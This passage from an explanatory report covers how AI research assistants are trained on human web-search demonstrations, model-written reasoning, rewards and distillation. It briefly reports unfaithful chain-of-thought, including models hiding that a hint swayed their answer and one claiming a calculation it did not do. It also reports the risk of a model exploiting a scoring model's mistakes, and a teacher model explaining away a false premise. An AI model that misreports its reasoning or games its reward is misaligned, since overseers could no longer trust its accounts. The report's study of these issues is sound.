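so a gain of 0.13 means that people would prefer the new model's answers about 53% of the time. The 68% that came from selection corresponds to a difference of about 0.75, or nearly six doublings. If the trend continued, matching it with demonstrations alone would take about 350,000 of them. That is a long way beyond the range the researchers tested, which went from an eighth of the data to all of it. But selection wasn't cheap either, since contractors spent more than twice as long on comparisons as on demonstrations.

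The researchers also tested WebGPT on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, but only 54% were both true and informative. One false answer was that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues suspect that WebGPT relied on bad sources because these questions differed from the Reddit ones. If so, a collector who wants a model to handle misleading questions well should include some in the demonstrations.

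### Recording first and adding the reasoning later

Several newer projects record what people do and then have a language model write the thoughts they might have had. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 22,625 tasks this way, covering more than 140 applications and 190 websites. Most of the tasks are unrelated to research, but the same method would work for web searches.

Like Meta's recording programme, the software runs in the background on people's own computers, but unlike Meta's, it lets people review a recording before they decide whether to upload it. They chose their own tasks from a list of about 200 applications and websites, or made up new ones with the help of video tutorials. The instructions asked for tasks of more than 15 steps, which may have encouraged people to pad short ones.

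A single task can produce thousands of mouse movements and key presses. The software reduces them to a few actions, such as "click here" or "type this text", and matches each action with a screenshot from just before it. For clicks, Wang and colleagues use a screenshot from before the mouse began to move. In the instant before a click, the pointer is already on the button, so the model can succeed by clicking wherever the pointer is.

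Training on the pictures and actions alone gave poor results. The model completed only 4.4% of tasks in OSWorld, a standard test of computer use. The researchers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, add reasoning text in three roles:

1. One copy compares the screen before and after each action and judges whether the action was correct and necessary. Training skips the steps it rejects, though later reasoning can still refer to the mistake.
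2. Another writes the thought that supposedly preceded the action. It sees the goal, the earlier steps, the screen and the action itself, with a red mark where the person clicked.
3. A third rewrites the person's description of the goal to make it more precise.

In a separate comparison, the success rate was 11.5% with a short form of reasoning text and 15.3% with this longer, more reflective reasoning. That is about 14 more tasks out of 369, and some of the gain may be luck, because Wang and colleagues found that results on this test vary a lot between runs. The largest model trained with their full method reached 45%.

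Two of the three roles could cause problems in a data set about research. A model that scores each step by what it changed may mark a second source that agrees with the first as unnecessary, and the check would then be left out of training. The rewritten goals may also be clearer than anything the person had in mind at the start. If someone sets out to "find a leather jacket" and ends up with a brown one for under $200, a precise goal written afterwards hides that she worked out what she wanted along the way.

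### A retrospective report by someone else

A model writes the added reasoning afterwards, though the first person and present tense make it look like a transcript of someone thinking aloud. A searcher who describes her own work afterwards can remember at least some of her thoughts, but the model has only the record, like the outsiders whom Nisbett and Wilson asked to guess what had influenced other people's choices.

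Such guesses are often right, because people often act for obvious reasons. They are most likely to be wrong when the person acted by accident or out of habit. In the railway station example, a model might explain that the searcher quickly left the enthusiast's website because "This site gives no sources", although she may just as well have believed the date and wanted a second source.

Some descriptions of this method overstate what it can recover. For *WebChain*, Fan, Wan and colleagues (2026) recorded 31,725 short web tasks, averaging about a minute each, and had a model write a rationale for every step. They say this "exposes the latent cognitive process". But the people doing the tasks were following instructions that another model had written. The rationales may explain the clicks well, but they can't be checked against what the people were thinking, because nobody recorded it.

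Mistakes can also build up. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), the model that reconstructs the thought behind each step is also given its reconstructions from earlier steps. If it wrongly attributes one of the searcher's early clicks to a distrust of blogs, it may explain her later clicks the same way.

*UI-TARS* (2025) identifies another problem, which is that a model that knows the action in advance may write a thought that merely justifies it. The paper proposes hiding the action, having the model generate several thoughts, each with its own action, and keeping a thought that leads to what the person did. That thought could have led to the action, but it isn't necessarily what the person was thinking, since both explanations of why the searcher left the enthusiast's website lead to the same click. The method also produces no thought for a step if none of the model's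 attempts matches the person's action, and those may be the steps where an expert knew something the model didn't.

Model-written thoughts also tend to be tidier than real ones. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared models' predictions of what learners would say next with what the learners actually said while using a tutoring program. Its subtitle describes the models as "overly coherent, verbose, and confident". Real speech, such as "no, they're selling them", is harder to follow but shows more of the person's uncertainty.

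The added text can still be useful. A model writes it after the work is over, so it can't change how the person searches, and a sensible reason may teach an assistant more than the true one would. If a searcher left a page because the doorbell rang, most developers would prefer an invented remark about missing sources, though they couldn't then claim that the assistant learned its reasons from people.

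The person who did the search can also write the account of it afterwards. In *TEC* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), 46 people, mostly university students, answered 58 factual questions that WebGPT had originally got wrong. After each wrong answer, participants watched a replay of their own session, said what had gone wrong and planned their next attempt. This produced 2,946 accounts by people who could remember at least some of the search.

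These accounts also have weaknesses. Participants wrote them knowing that they had failed, and planning a correction probably changes how they search next time. People who blamed the format of their answer planned to correct the format in 57% of cases. Zhang and colleagues see such patterns as evidence that participants genuinely diagnosed their failures, but someone filling in the form without much thought would probably make the same match.

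### Rebuilding research from what it left behind

Recording experts throughout a research project is expensive, so some collectors work from files that already exist. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used the histories of code that researchers had published with their papers. These histories are stored in Git, software that keeps a dated copy of every change. A language model grouped the changes into decisions, such as trying a new method or adding an experiment, and a check rejected any decision without a matching passage in the code.

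The result covers 13,271 decisions from 599 artificial intelligence projects. Researchers later abandoned or replaced 24% of those decisions, and a finished paper would usually leave them out. The data is useful evidence of false starts, and the researchers weren't working for a data collector. But only about 4% of the papers had a history detailed enough to use, so the sample favours people who save their code often and publish the whole history. The model also read each paper's title and abstract before interpreting the code, which may have made early changes look more purposeful than they were.

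Gong and colleagues tested whether these histories contain something that papers don't. They had a model predict the next decision in 134 other projects, after seeing only the first one, two or three. A second model scored each prediction from 0 to 4 for its similarity to what the researchers had really done. The average scores were:

- 1.33 with no advice
- 1.33 with advice drawn from finished papers
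- 1.35 with advice drawn from histories in scrambled order
- 1.62 with advice drawn from histories in the right order

Most of the useful information therefore seems to be in the order of the decisions. But the test measures resemblance to what people did, and their next decision may not have been good.

*IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) used models to write 1,170 research processes that could have led to existing papers and proposals. The main danger is hindsight, because a model that knows the ending may have the imaginary researcher search for a method before anything has suggested it. Guo therefore has one model write each step without seeing the ending, and a second model that knows the ending check the result. A process fails if the final conclusions appear too early, or if the researcher looks up the full title of a paper that no earlier search had turned up.

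These checks catch obvious giveaways, but the second model still steers every process towards an idea that somebody thought worth writing up. Guo says the sequence of stages is a convention for training, not a claim about how all scientists work. A data set like this is closer to traces produced entirely by models, as in *OpenResearcher* (2026), than to a recording of a person.

### What the documentation should state

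Someone who receives a set of demonstrations usually can't tell from the files which parts came from a person, so the collector has to record that, along with the conditions under which people worked.

| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| People | How the collector found them, what they know about the subject, and how much of the data each one supplied |
| Questions | Who wrote them, who wanted the answers, and the original wording of any goal that someone later rewrote |
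| Conditions | The full instructions, the pay, and what people knew about the recording and could pause or delete |
| Interface | What people could see and do, which sites the collector blocked, and how the model's view differed |
| Removals | How many sessions and steps the collector dropped or merged, and by what rule |
| Words | Whether the person spoke them during the task or wrote them later, or a model supplied them |
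| Checks | Any comparison with people working in silence, and how many statements the log supported or contradicted |

Wang and colleagues document some aspects of their sample well. They list seven sources for their 634 annotators. The 294 people from the crowd-work site Prolific contributed 1,218 recordings, about four each, while 14 people at one company contributed 1,975, about 141 each. Developers can use these counts to identify which recordings might lead an assistant to copy a few people's habits. The researchers also acknowledge that requiring informed consent excludes people who understand the risks and decline.

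The published costs were about $20,000 for the recordings, or roughly 90 cents a task, and about 60 cents a task for the added reasoning. At that price, buyers can expect to find added reasoning in many data sets, whether or not they are labeled as containing it.

Combining older data sets should involve the same care. *Universal Retrieval for Multimodal Trajectory Modeling* (2025) merges five collections of human traces, one of which had no screenshots. The researchers had a model complete the code of that collection's web pages, then rendered screenshots from the result. This affected only 140 of 7,747 tasks, but the screenshots in those tasks may not match what the person saw.

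A general description isn't enough when a single demonstration mixes material from different sources. Each step needs its own labels. For the moment when the searcher leaves the railway enthusiast's website, the file might contain:

- **Action:** returned to the results at 14:02:44
- **Searcher's words:** none
- **Added reason:** "This site gives no sources."
- **Written by:** a language model, with its name and version
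- **Writer had seen:** the page, this action and all later steps

With these labels, a developer can train one model with the added reasons and one without, then compare them. The collector should also keep the original recording, if the searcher has agreed, so that others can redo the conversion if they find a fault in it.

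## What a model learns from distorted demonstrations, and how to test for it

Labels show a developer where a set of demonstrations departs from ordinary research, but not how those departures will affect a model. Part of the answer follows from the loss that behaviour cloning lowers, −Σ log p(aₜ | hₜ), where a is an action and h the record before it. Suppose the same situation comes up many times in the data, and demonstrators went back to the search results in 70% of cases and kept reading in the other 30%. If the model gives "go back" a probability of p, its average loss there is

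−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p).

That is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 0.61 when p is 0.7 and 0.76 when p is 0.9. It is lowest when p is exactly 0.7. With enough data, the model therefore reproduces how often people did something, regardless of why they did it. The table applies this to four kinds of fault, using invented figures.

| Fault | In the recordings | In the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity | Talking makes people open a site's "about us" page on 30% of visits instead of 10% | Opens the page on 30% of visits |
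| False reports | People drawn to a tidy layout say they trust the author | Praises the authors of tidy pages |
| Sampling | Five people supply half the sessions and always start with an encyclopedia, which nobody else does | Starts with an encyclopedia half the time |
| Conversion | An editor has deleted every visit to a useless page | Has no example of leaving one |

Real situations rarely repeat exactly, so a model has to generalise from similar ones and won't closely match how often each action appears in the demonstrations. Its behaviour also depends on how it picks actions. If it gives going back a probability of 70% and samples from its probabilities, it will go back 70% of the time. If it always takes the most probable action, it will go back every time, so a habit that most demonstrators had becomes a fixed rule.

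### Acting on something the record leaves out

A harder problem arises when demonstrators act on information that isn't in the record. Suppose a developer records experts answering questions in their own field. They know the answer to 70% of the questions and write it down without searching, and they search for the rest. The record contains the questions and the actions, but not what the experts knew. If u stands for that missing fact, the model can only learn the average over it:

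p(a | h) = Σ p(a | h, u) p(u | h), summing over the possible values of u.

Here the probability of skipping the search is 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.7. The experts followed a sensible rule, which was to search when they didn't know. The model learns to skip the search 70% of the time whether it knows the answer or not. If it happens to know the answers to 40% of its users' questions, they divide like this:

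| | Skips the search | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Doesn't know | 42% | 18% |

The model guesses on 42% of all questions, though the experts never guessed. If it always takes the most probable action, it never searches and guesses on 60%.

This example assumes that a question gives no clue about whether the expert knew the answer. In practice, a model could learn that experts look up obscure dates but not famous ones. That would help, but the pattern reflects what the experts knew, and a model's knowledge may have different gaps.

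The analysis comes from Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, who illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model trained on the expert's choices, without that knowledge, picks each box half the time. Its next prediction is worse. In the data, every box that the expert opened contained the prize, so

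P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1.

But when the model has picked the box itself, the choice carries no information about where the prize is. The correct figure is

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2,

where "do" marks an action that the model chose without the expert's knowledge. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion. In the search example, whenever an expert skipped the search, a correct and confident answer followed. A model that has just skipped a search is therefore likely to write a confident answer too, although it knows the answer in only 28 of every 70 such cases.

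The mistake can also build on itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated an expert choosing among five slot machines. One machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert picked the best one in 60% of rounds. A model then imitated the expert for 20 rounds without knowing which machine was best. When it treated its own past choices as if the expert had made them, it settled on the wrong machine in two of the three runs shown. When it learned only from the payouts, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the last rounds of all three runs. A research assistant could similarly get stuck on a poor website, because each visit makes the site look more like one a knowledgeable person would choose.

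Neither more demonstrations nor a larger model removes this bias. In the paper's words, "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions". Recordings alone can't correct the bias, because they don't show what would have happened after the model did something the demonstrator didn't do. But the bias is small if the record reveals most of what the expert knew.

Later work makes assumptions about what is missing. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates information that only the expert had from noise, such as wind, that the expert couldn't observe either. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a compass whose reading correlates with an expert's turns because the wind affects both. A model that sees the compass but not the wind could learn to steer by the compass.

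A time limit could have the same effect in web research. If contractors stop when their hour is up and the record omits the time, the data will show that people tend to stop after opening many pages. A model may then learn to stop after a certain number of pages, whether or not it has an answer.

If experts think aloud, the recording can include some of the missing information. When an expert says "1964, I remember that", the model can learn that people don't search after such a remark. But once trained, it has to produce the remark itself. If experts made similar remarks on 70% of questions, the model may make them about as often, including when it doesn't know the date. The developer would have to make the remark depend on what the model knows, for example by first testing which questions it answers correctly without searching.

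### Small errors in long sessions

Errors also accumulate. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and each step is independent of the others, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

About 82% of 20-step sessions would therefore stay clean, falling to 37% at 100 steps and 5% at 300. Keeping 90% of 100-step sessions clean would require an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

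Assuming that mistakes are independent is probably too optimistic. As *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) explains, a mistake takes the model into situations the demonstrations don't cover, where it is more likely to make another. The model has also never seen the results of actions the experts didn't take, so it has little basis for recovering. A model that recovers immediately from every mistake takes one wrong step per 100-step session on average. If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is about 37.

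Sessions in which people open a bad page, notice and back out are therefore among the most useful to keep. A longer session isn't always worse, though, because research often gives the model another chance to find an error, as when a second source contradicts a wrong date from the first.

Compounding error matters less as the model gets better at predicting what demonstrators do, but the bias from hidden knowledge remains. A model that predicted the experts' behaviour perfectly would still skip 70% of searches, regardless of what it knows.

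### Learning to search or learning to explain

When recordings include speech or added reasoning, the model has to predict the words as well as the action. If w stands for the words at one step, the loss splits into two parts:

−log p(w, a | h) = −log p(w | h) − log p(a | h, w).

The model can reduce its loss on the explanation by learning to sound like the demonstrator, and its loss on the action by learning which action suits the page. It can do both without the action depending on the explanation. The explanation also makes up most of the text the model has to predict (92% of the words, for a 60-word explanation and a five-word command), so a developer who watches only the overall loss might see it fall while the model's choice of pages barely improves.

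A model can use one method to add numbers and describe another when asked to explain its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

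That explanation came after the answer, so it couldn't have affected it. Reasoning that a model writes before answering can affect the answer, because the model uses that text to produce what follows. When Anthropic studied a model working out the square root of 0.64, its internal activity matched the steps it wrote. When the model claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, Anthropic's tools showed no sign of a calculation, and if the question contained a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint. The tools capture only a fraction of the computation, even for short questions, so they may have missed a calculation. The evidence that the model followed its written steps for the square root is therefore stronger than the evidence that it didn't calculate the cosine.

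Researchers call reasoning text *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires faithful text to identify all the causally important factors and how they relate to one another. Faithfulness is close to veridicality in human reports.

The usual test for omission resembles Nisbett and Wilson's stockings experiment. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as a note that an expert favours answer C, and see whether the model switches to C without mentioning the note. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned relying on such hints less than 20% of the time. These models had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards results instead of imitation, so human demonstrations alone can't explain the omissions.

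A model's text can leave out a hint and still be true in what it does say. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work by Zaman and Srivastava suggesting that a model may leave out an influential cue because it has limited room to write.

Reasoning text seems more trustworthy when the model needs it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which the text tended to be faithful if the model couldn't do the task without it. Boppana and colleagues found that in other cases a model may keep writing long after its answer is fixed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests how much the text influences the model by inserting errors into it and observing what the model does next. It reports that this influence depends on how difficult the task is.

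A developer could adapt this method to web research. Suppose a model writes "This site gives no sources" and then leaves the site 80% of the time. The developer replaces the sentence with "This site cites the county records" and runs the step again on the same page. If the model still leaves 80% of the time, the original sentence had little effect on its decision.

Training on reasoning text can improve a model's performance even when details in the text are wrong. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on long worked solutions that included reflection and backtracking. Using solutions with wrong answers, or removing the reasoning keywords, made little difference, but the structure of the solutions was critical. So a model can learn when to go back and check, for example, even from solutions that contain errors. This may not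 extend to web research, because a reason for leaving a page is useful mainly if it correctly describes the page.

Two experiments with recorded sessions also found benefits. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) trained models to predict what people did next on a shopping website. For most models, adding reasons written by another model raised accuracy by 3.5% to 69% in relative terms. The models trained without reasons also had none during testing, so the gain could come from learning from reasons, from writing them before each prediction, or from both.

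In the other experiment, from *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a small model learned from a larger model's web sessions and then attempted the tasks in WebArena, which tests how well models use websites.

| Reasoning text in the training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete, averaging 1,011 characters per block | 41.5% |
| None | 33.6% |
| Cut off after 500 characters | 31.0% |
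| Cut off after 250 characters | 26.8% |

Reasoning that stopped mid-thought was worse than no reasoning. This result may not apply to thinking aloud, although thinking aloud is full of fragments. A remark like "no, they're selling them" is short because the speaker had nothing to add, whereas the truncated text may have lost the part that led to the action. The experiment doesn't show whether the harm came from that loss or from the text being fragmentary.

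Another result from the same paper looks like a case of hidden knowledge. When the larger model had more room to think before producing its sessions, its visible reasoning didn't get any longer, and the small model trained on those sessions succeeded only 24.4% of the time. The paper's explanation is that the small model could learn only from what was visible.

### How people's traces differ from models' traces

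If models trained on people's traces learned to reason as people do, their traces should resemble people's. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared the two on 30 problems that needed no special expertise. Ten were story problems with definite answers, ten asked for a diagnosis and a solution, and ten were open-ended cases. People recruited online made 1,346 recordings of themselves thinking aloud, and 15 models each solved every problem once, producing 450 traces. GPT-4.1 scored every trace for 28 features of reasoning, such as checking a step or working backwards.

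After adjusting for length, 25 of the 28 features were more common in the models' traces. The two clear exceptions were awareness of context (attention to one's own circumstances and to other people), which was the larger, and self-awareness, which includes remarks about what one knows or is good at. In one problem, a friend is slow to answer text messages. One participant said this hurt because timely messages made them feel reassured. Olmo-3-7B, a small model, reached a similar diagnosis in more than twice as many words, referring to "the user" as if from outside.

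People's and models' traces differed more when the answers were wrong. Logical coherence, scored from 0 to 2 and adjusted for length, averaged 1.81 in people's correct traces and 1.02 in their incorrect ones, compared with 1.94 and 1.76 for models. Incoherence is therefore a useful warning of a wrong answer in a person's trace, but a model can reason coherently and still get the answer wrong. Models' traces contained far less checking of individual steps when the answer was wrong, which makes a lack of checking a better warning for them.

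People also talked more about their goals and limits on open-ended problems than on well-defined ones, while models did the opposite. The researchers suggest that the models learned to check their work on problems with verifiable answers. Much of web research has no such answer, so a model with this pattern would check its work less there, even though that research may need the most checking.

Some of these differences could come from the method. People were speaking while the models were writing, and people tend not to mention practised steps. A language model may also recognise the categories it is looking for more easily in tidy prose than in transcribed speech. For questions without a definite answer, another model's response was the standard for correctness, which may have favoured the models. The published averages imply that only about 90 of the model traces were wrong, so the comparison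 of failures relies mostly on people's failures. The models were open models from 2025 or earlier, well behind today's best.

The results still matter for filtering demonstrations. Comments about strategy, progress and one's own ability made up 25% of the scored reasoning in people's incorrect traces and 17% in their correct ones. A developer who keeps only sessions with correct answers will therefore discard a disproportionate share of the moments when people doubted themselves. The remaining data may teach a model to sound more certain than the people did.

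Models already tend to sound too certain when they imitate learners. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* compares GPT-4.1's predictions of students' next remarks with what the students actually said, using 630 remarks by ten chemistry students. The predictions followed more closely from the previous remark than the students' own words did, and the gap doubled when the model also saw the problem and the tutoring program's feedback. After one student said only "Two atoms", the model began "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and reconstructed the whole solution.

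The model also had to predict whether the student would get the next step right. Students succeeded about 36% of the time, but the model put their chances at 69% on average. The extra information raised that average to 83% without making the model much better at telling which steps would succeed.

GPT-4.1 received only a short instruction to act as a novice and no training on the students' speech, so the study describes a model's default style, not the effect of training on think-aloud recordings. Such training might well produce shorter and less certain text. But a model could learn to write "hmm" and "wait" in the right places without changing how it chooses pages.

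### Training on three versions of the same tasks

A direct test would record people doing the same tasks in silence, while thinking aloud, and while explaining, then train an otherwise identical model on each set of recordings. No such experiment seems to have been published. *UI-TARS*, for example, used human sessions both with and without added thoughts, but used them to train a single model.

The closest evidence is about people who know they are teaching. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2016) found that people act differently when they demonstrate a task than when they just do it. Algorithms that infer a person's goal from their actions learned better from the demonstrations. Less natural behaviour may therefore be better training material.

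In *Show or Tell?* (2020), however, most people who taught a game by demonstration just played as well as they could. Their scores did not differ reliably from those of people playing alone (p = 0.35). But the two groups could have reached similar scores through different moves, so this doesn't rule out the kind of change Ho and colleagues found.

For web research, the developer would assign people at random to work in silence, think aloud or explain each step, with the same questions, pay, browser and time limit. Three sets of recordings can then train five models:

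| Model | Recordings | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Silent | Actions |
| B | Thinking aloud | Actions |
| C | Thinking aloud | Words and actions |
| D | Explaining | Actions |
| E | Explaining | Words and actions |

Models A and B differ only in whether the demonstrators talked, so comparing them shows whether the effect of talking on people carries over to the model. B and C learn from the same sessions, so any difference between them comes from the words. If C sounds like the demonstrators but searches exactly as B does, it has learned how they talk but nothing more about how they search. Comparing D with E tests the effect of explanations in the same way.

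*TimeWarp* (2026) provides a template for separating words from actions. It starts with model responses that contain an action, reasoning, a plan and notes for later, and trains on eight combinations of these parts. It would also be useful to train a sixth model on the sessions from B, but with words spoken by other people who had viewed the same page. If this model did as well as C, the benefit would come from having some relevant text rather than from each searcher's own thoughts.

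The models' sessions then need comparing with natural ones, in which people pursued their own questions in silence on their own computers. The models should receive the goals that those people wrote down, word for word. Useful measures include:

- the number of distinct queries
- how often the searcher returns to the results
- how often they correct a note or change an answer after finding a contradiction
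- how many more pages they open once they have seen the answer, and how often they stop without one

Averages can hide differences, so the developer should also compare how the moves are distributed. These figures are invented:

| Next move | Natural sessions | Model A | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| New query | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Return to results | 45% | 40% | 25% |
| Open a page | 30% | 28% | 30% |
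| Stop | 10% | 12% | 15% |

Half the sum of the differences from the natural sessions is 7 points for A and 20 for E. Li, Kargupta and colleagues use the same measure to compare how traces divide between kinds of reasoning. Two random halves of the natural sessions will also differ slightly, as will two models trained on the same data, so each version needs several training runs. If even model A is far from the natural sessions, talking can't be the only cause. The assigned questions, the pay or the recording may matter more, as Russell and Grimes's results on assigned tasks would suggest.

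The developer can look for hidden knowledge in the same experiment by giving each model some questions it can answer without searching and others it can't. If a model skips the search equally often for both, it has copied how often the demonstrators skipped it but not their rule for when to skip it. Changing a sentence of reasoning in models C and E, as described earlier, would show whether the written reasoning affects what they do.

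Answer quality needs a separate score. Model E might resemble ordinary searchers the least and still give the best answers, because explaining made its demonstrators more careful.

Recording 500 half-hour sessions in each of the three conditions would take 750 hours, about half the time that WebGPT's demonstrations took. The developer can compare the three sets of sessions before training any models. If people opened much the same pages in much the same order in all three, model A can stand in for B and D, which leaves three models to train.

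## When to use human traces and when to use other training signals

The experiment just described would show which kind of human recording trains the best model, but a developer may not need human recordings. The developer could instead reward a model for correct answers, have it imitate another model, or score each step it takes. The choice depends partly on whether the developer wants an assistant that is good at research or one that does research as people do. People who argue for these alternatives usually assume the first aim.

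### Rewarding correct answers

Training on final answers requires questions with known answers, but no record of how anyone found them. The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that newer models have long since overtaken. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe an initial version called R1-Zero. It made 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt earned 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, plus a small complication for using the required layout. Training then made each attempt more or less probable according to its advantage:

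A = (reward − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

If four attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The formula doesn't depend on how the model reasoned. Even so, R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its attempts grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had trained it on examples of doing so at this stage. It may have learned the basics earlier, from the large amount of mathematics and code in its initial training text.

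Guo and colleagues argue that a model trained to copy people can't do much better than they do and won't discover methods that people don't use. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of the same work, adds that the answers people write for training often leave out reflection and checking. Finished solutions do often omit these steps, but recordings of people thinking aloud contain plenty of them.

OpenAI took a similar view of o1, its first reasoning model. The company's *Learning to reason with LLMs* credits reinforcement learning with improving the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons. When o1 came out, OpenAI's researchers said reinforcement learning had worked better than having people write the reasoning, but they gave no figures.

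DeepSeek's results don't settle whether human examples limit a model. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for the released model the researchers started again from the same base model. They first trained it on a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct attempts, which people and another language model had rewritten in a conversational first person, and then trained it with rewards.

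| Test (% correct) | R1-Zero | After imitating the rewritten attempts | After rewards for reasoning | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese school mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the drop from 77.9% to 59.0% to the small number of human-style examples. The model in the second column had only imitated those examples, and a few thousand of them had taken it most of the way from 15.6% to 77.9%, so the drop isn't clear evidence that the human style did harm. The released model matched R1-Zero on the AIME but stayed behind on the olympiad and the science questions. Either the human style or the other training it received could have caused that remaining gap. None of these models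 learned from recordings of people solving the problems, so the idea that human reasoning limits a model remains a hypothesis, as the researchers call it.

Rewards for correct answers also require a person or program to check the answers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because it was hard to tell whether they were correct. For tasks such as writing, it used examples that people had prepared and limited training with rewards to a few hundred steps. It set this limit because a model that trains for longer against another model's scores may learn to exploit that model's mistakes. In web research, it is easy to score an answer to "When did the station close?" but hard to score a response to "find a leather jacket".

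Even when the answer can be checked, this reward encourages guessing. A model with only a 5% chance of being right still gets a higher expected reward by answering, because "I couldn't find out" always scores 0. If the developer gives that response 0.3 instead, guessing has a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 30%.

Training with rewards also works poorly on very hard questions. If a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, all 16 attempts will fail 85% of the time. Every attempt then gets the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question. With a 10% chance, this happens only 19% of the time. Demonstrations can therefore help at the start of training by raising the chance of success, even if the model later learns mostly from rewards. *DeepResearch-9K* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that imitation helped small research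 models get started.

### Copying another model's searches

Those first demonstrations can come from a stronger model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 47.0% on the AIME when trained with rewards alone and 72.6% when trained to imitate about 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1. The preprint also states that such examples work better than human ones, but its scores compare the imitating models with other companies' models, which doesn't test that claim.

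*OpenResearcher* applies the same approach to web research. A teacher model, GPT-OSS-120B, attempted about 6,000 difficult questions 16 times each, using commands to search, open a page and find a phrase. It searched a stored collection of 15 million documents offline, which avoided paying for 5.76 million web searches. This produced more than 97,000 traces, some with over 100 actions. A smaller model trained to imitate the roughly 55,000 traces that ended in a correct answer scored 54.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of 830 research questions, compared with 20.8% without this training. The teacher scored 62.2%.

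Whether the traces ended in correct answers seemed to matter surprisingly little. A model trained only on traces with correct answers scored 54.8%, one trained only on traces with wrong answers scored 55.1%, and one trained on a mixture scored 54.5%. *OpenResearcher* concludes that a failed search can still teach a model how to look for evidence, much as worked solutions with wrong answers could teach reasoning in an experiment described earlier. But the test had 830 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of about three points, so it could have missed a modest difference. The failed traces were also nearly twice as long, averaging 72 actions against 38, and the additional actions to learn from may have made up for the wrong answers.

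Whether the teacher could find the evidence mattered far more. The researchers had supplemented the collection with documents containing the evidence for each answer. When they left these out, the teacher rarely found the evidence but still got 44% of its answers right, so it was probably relying on memory or on clues elsewhere. The model trained on those traces scored 6.4%, well below the untrained model. This looks like the hidden-knowledge problem described in the previous section.

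A model trained on synthetic traces can also learn the teacher model's bad habits. In DeepResearch-9K, a set of 9,000 questions with traces from another research model, the teacher answered 56% of the questions correctly overall and 24% of the hardest third. The traces behind its correct answers can contain mistakes too. One sample question asks for a library that holds part of an ancient biblical manuscript, in a city "once divided during the Cold War". The teacher finds the library in Leipzig, notes that the city was in East Germany, and decides that it "fits the 'divided' context". But the Cold War divided Germany and Berlin, not Leipzig. The model that wrote the question made a mistake, and the teacher explained it away. The trace still counts as a success because the teacher's answer matched the expected one.

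The low price of such data can also be misleading. Wu and colleagues put the cost at $200, but that covers only web search fees, not the roughly 8,000 hours they used on specialised processors.

### Judging each step

A person reading the Leipzig trace could mark that step as wrong even though the final answer earned full marks. Training on judgements of individual steps is called *process supervision*. These judgements can also identify which of 100 steps caused a failure, whereas a final score applies equally to all of them.

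Early results from supervising the steps of a solution were encouraging. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that models rewarded only for final answers solved about as many school arithmetic problems as models supervised on the steps, but more of their correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. In 2023 OpenAI collected about 800,000 human ratings of steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems and used them to train a model that scores solutions. Choosing the highest-scoring of many attempts solved 78% of test problems, compared with 72% when the scoring model had learned only from final answers.

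R1-Zero's reasoning improved when the researchers rewarded only its answers and layout, so OpenAI's statement that o1 learns to "hone its chain of thought" fits training with or without rewards for the reasoning process. But IESE's *Chain of Thought Reasoning, the New LLM Breakthrough* takes the statement as a strong sign that OpenAI rewarded the process.

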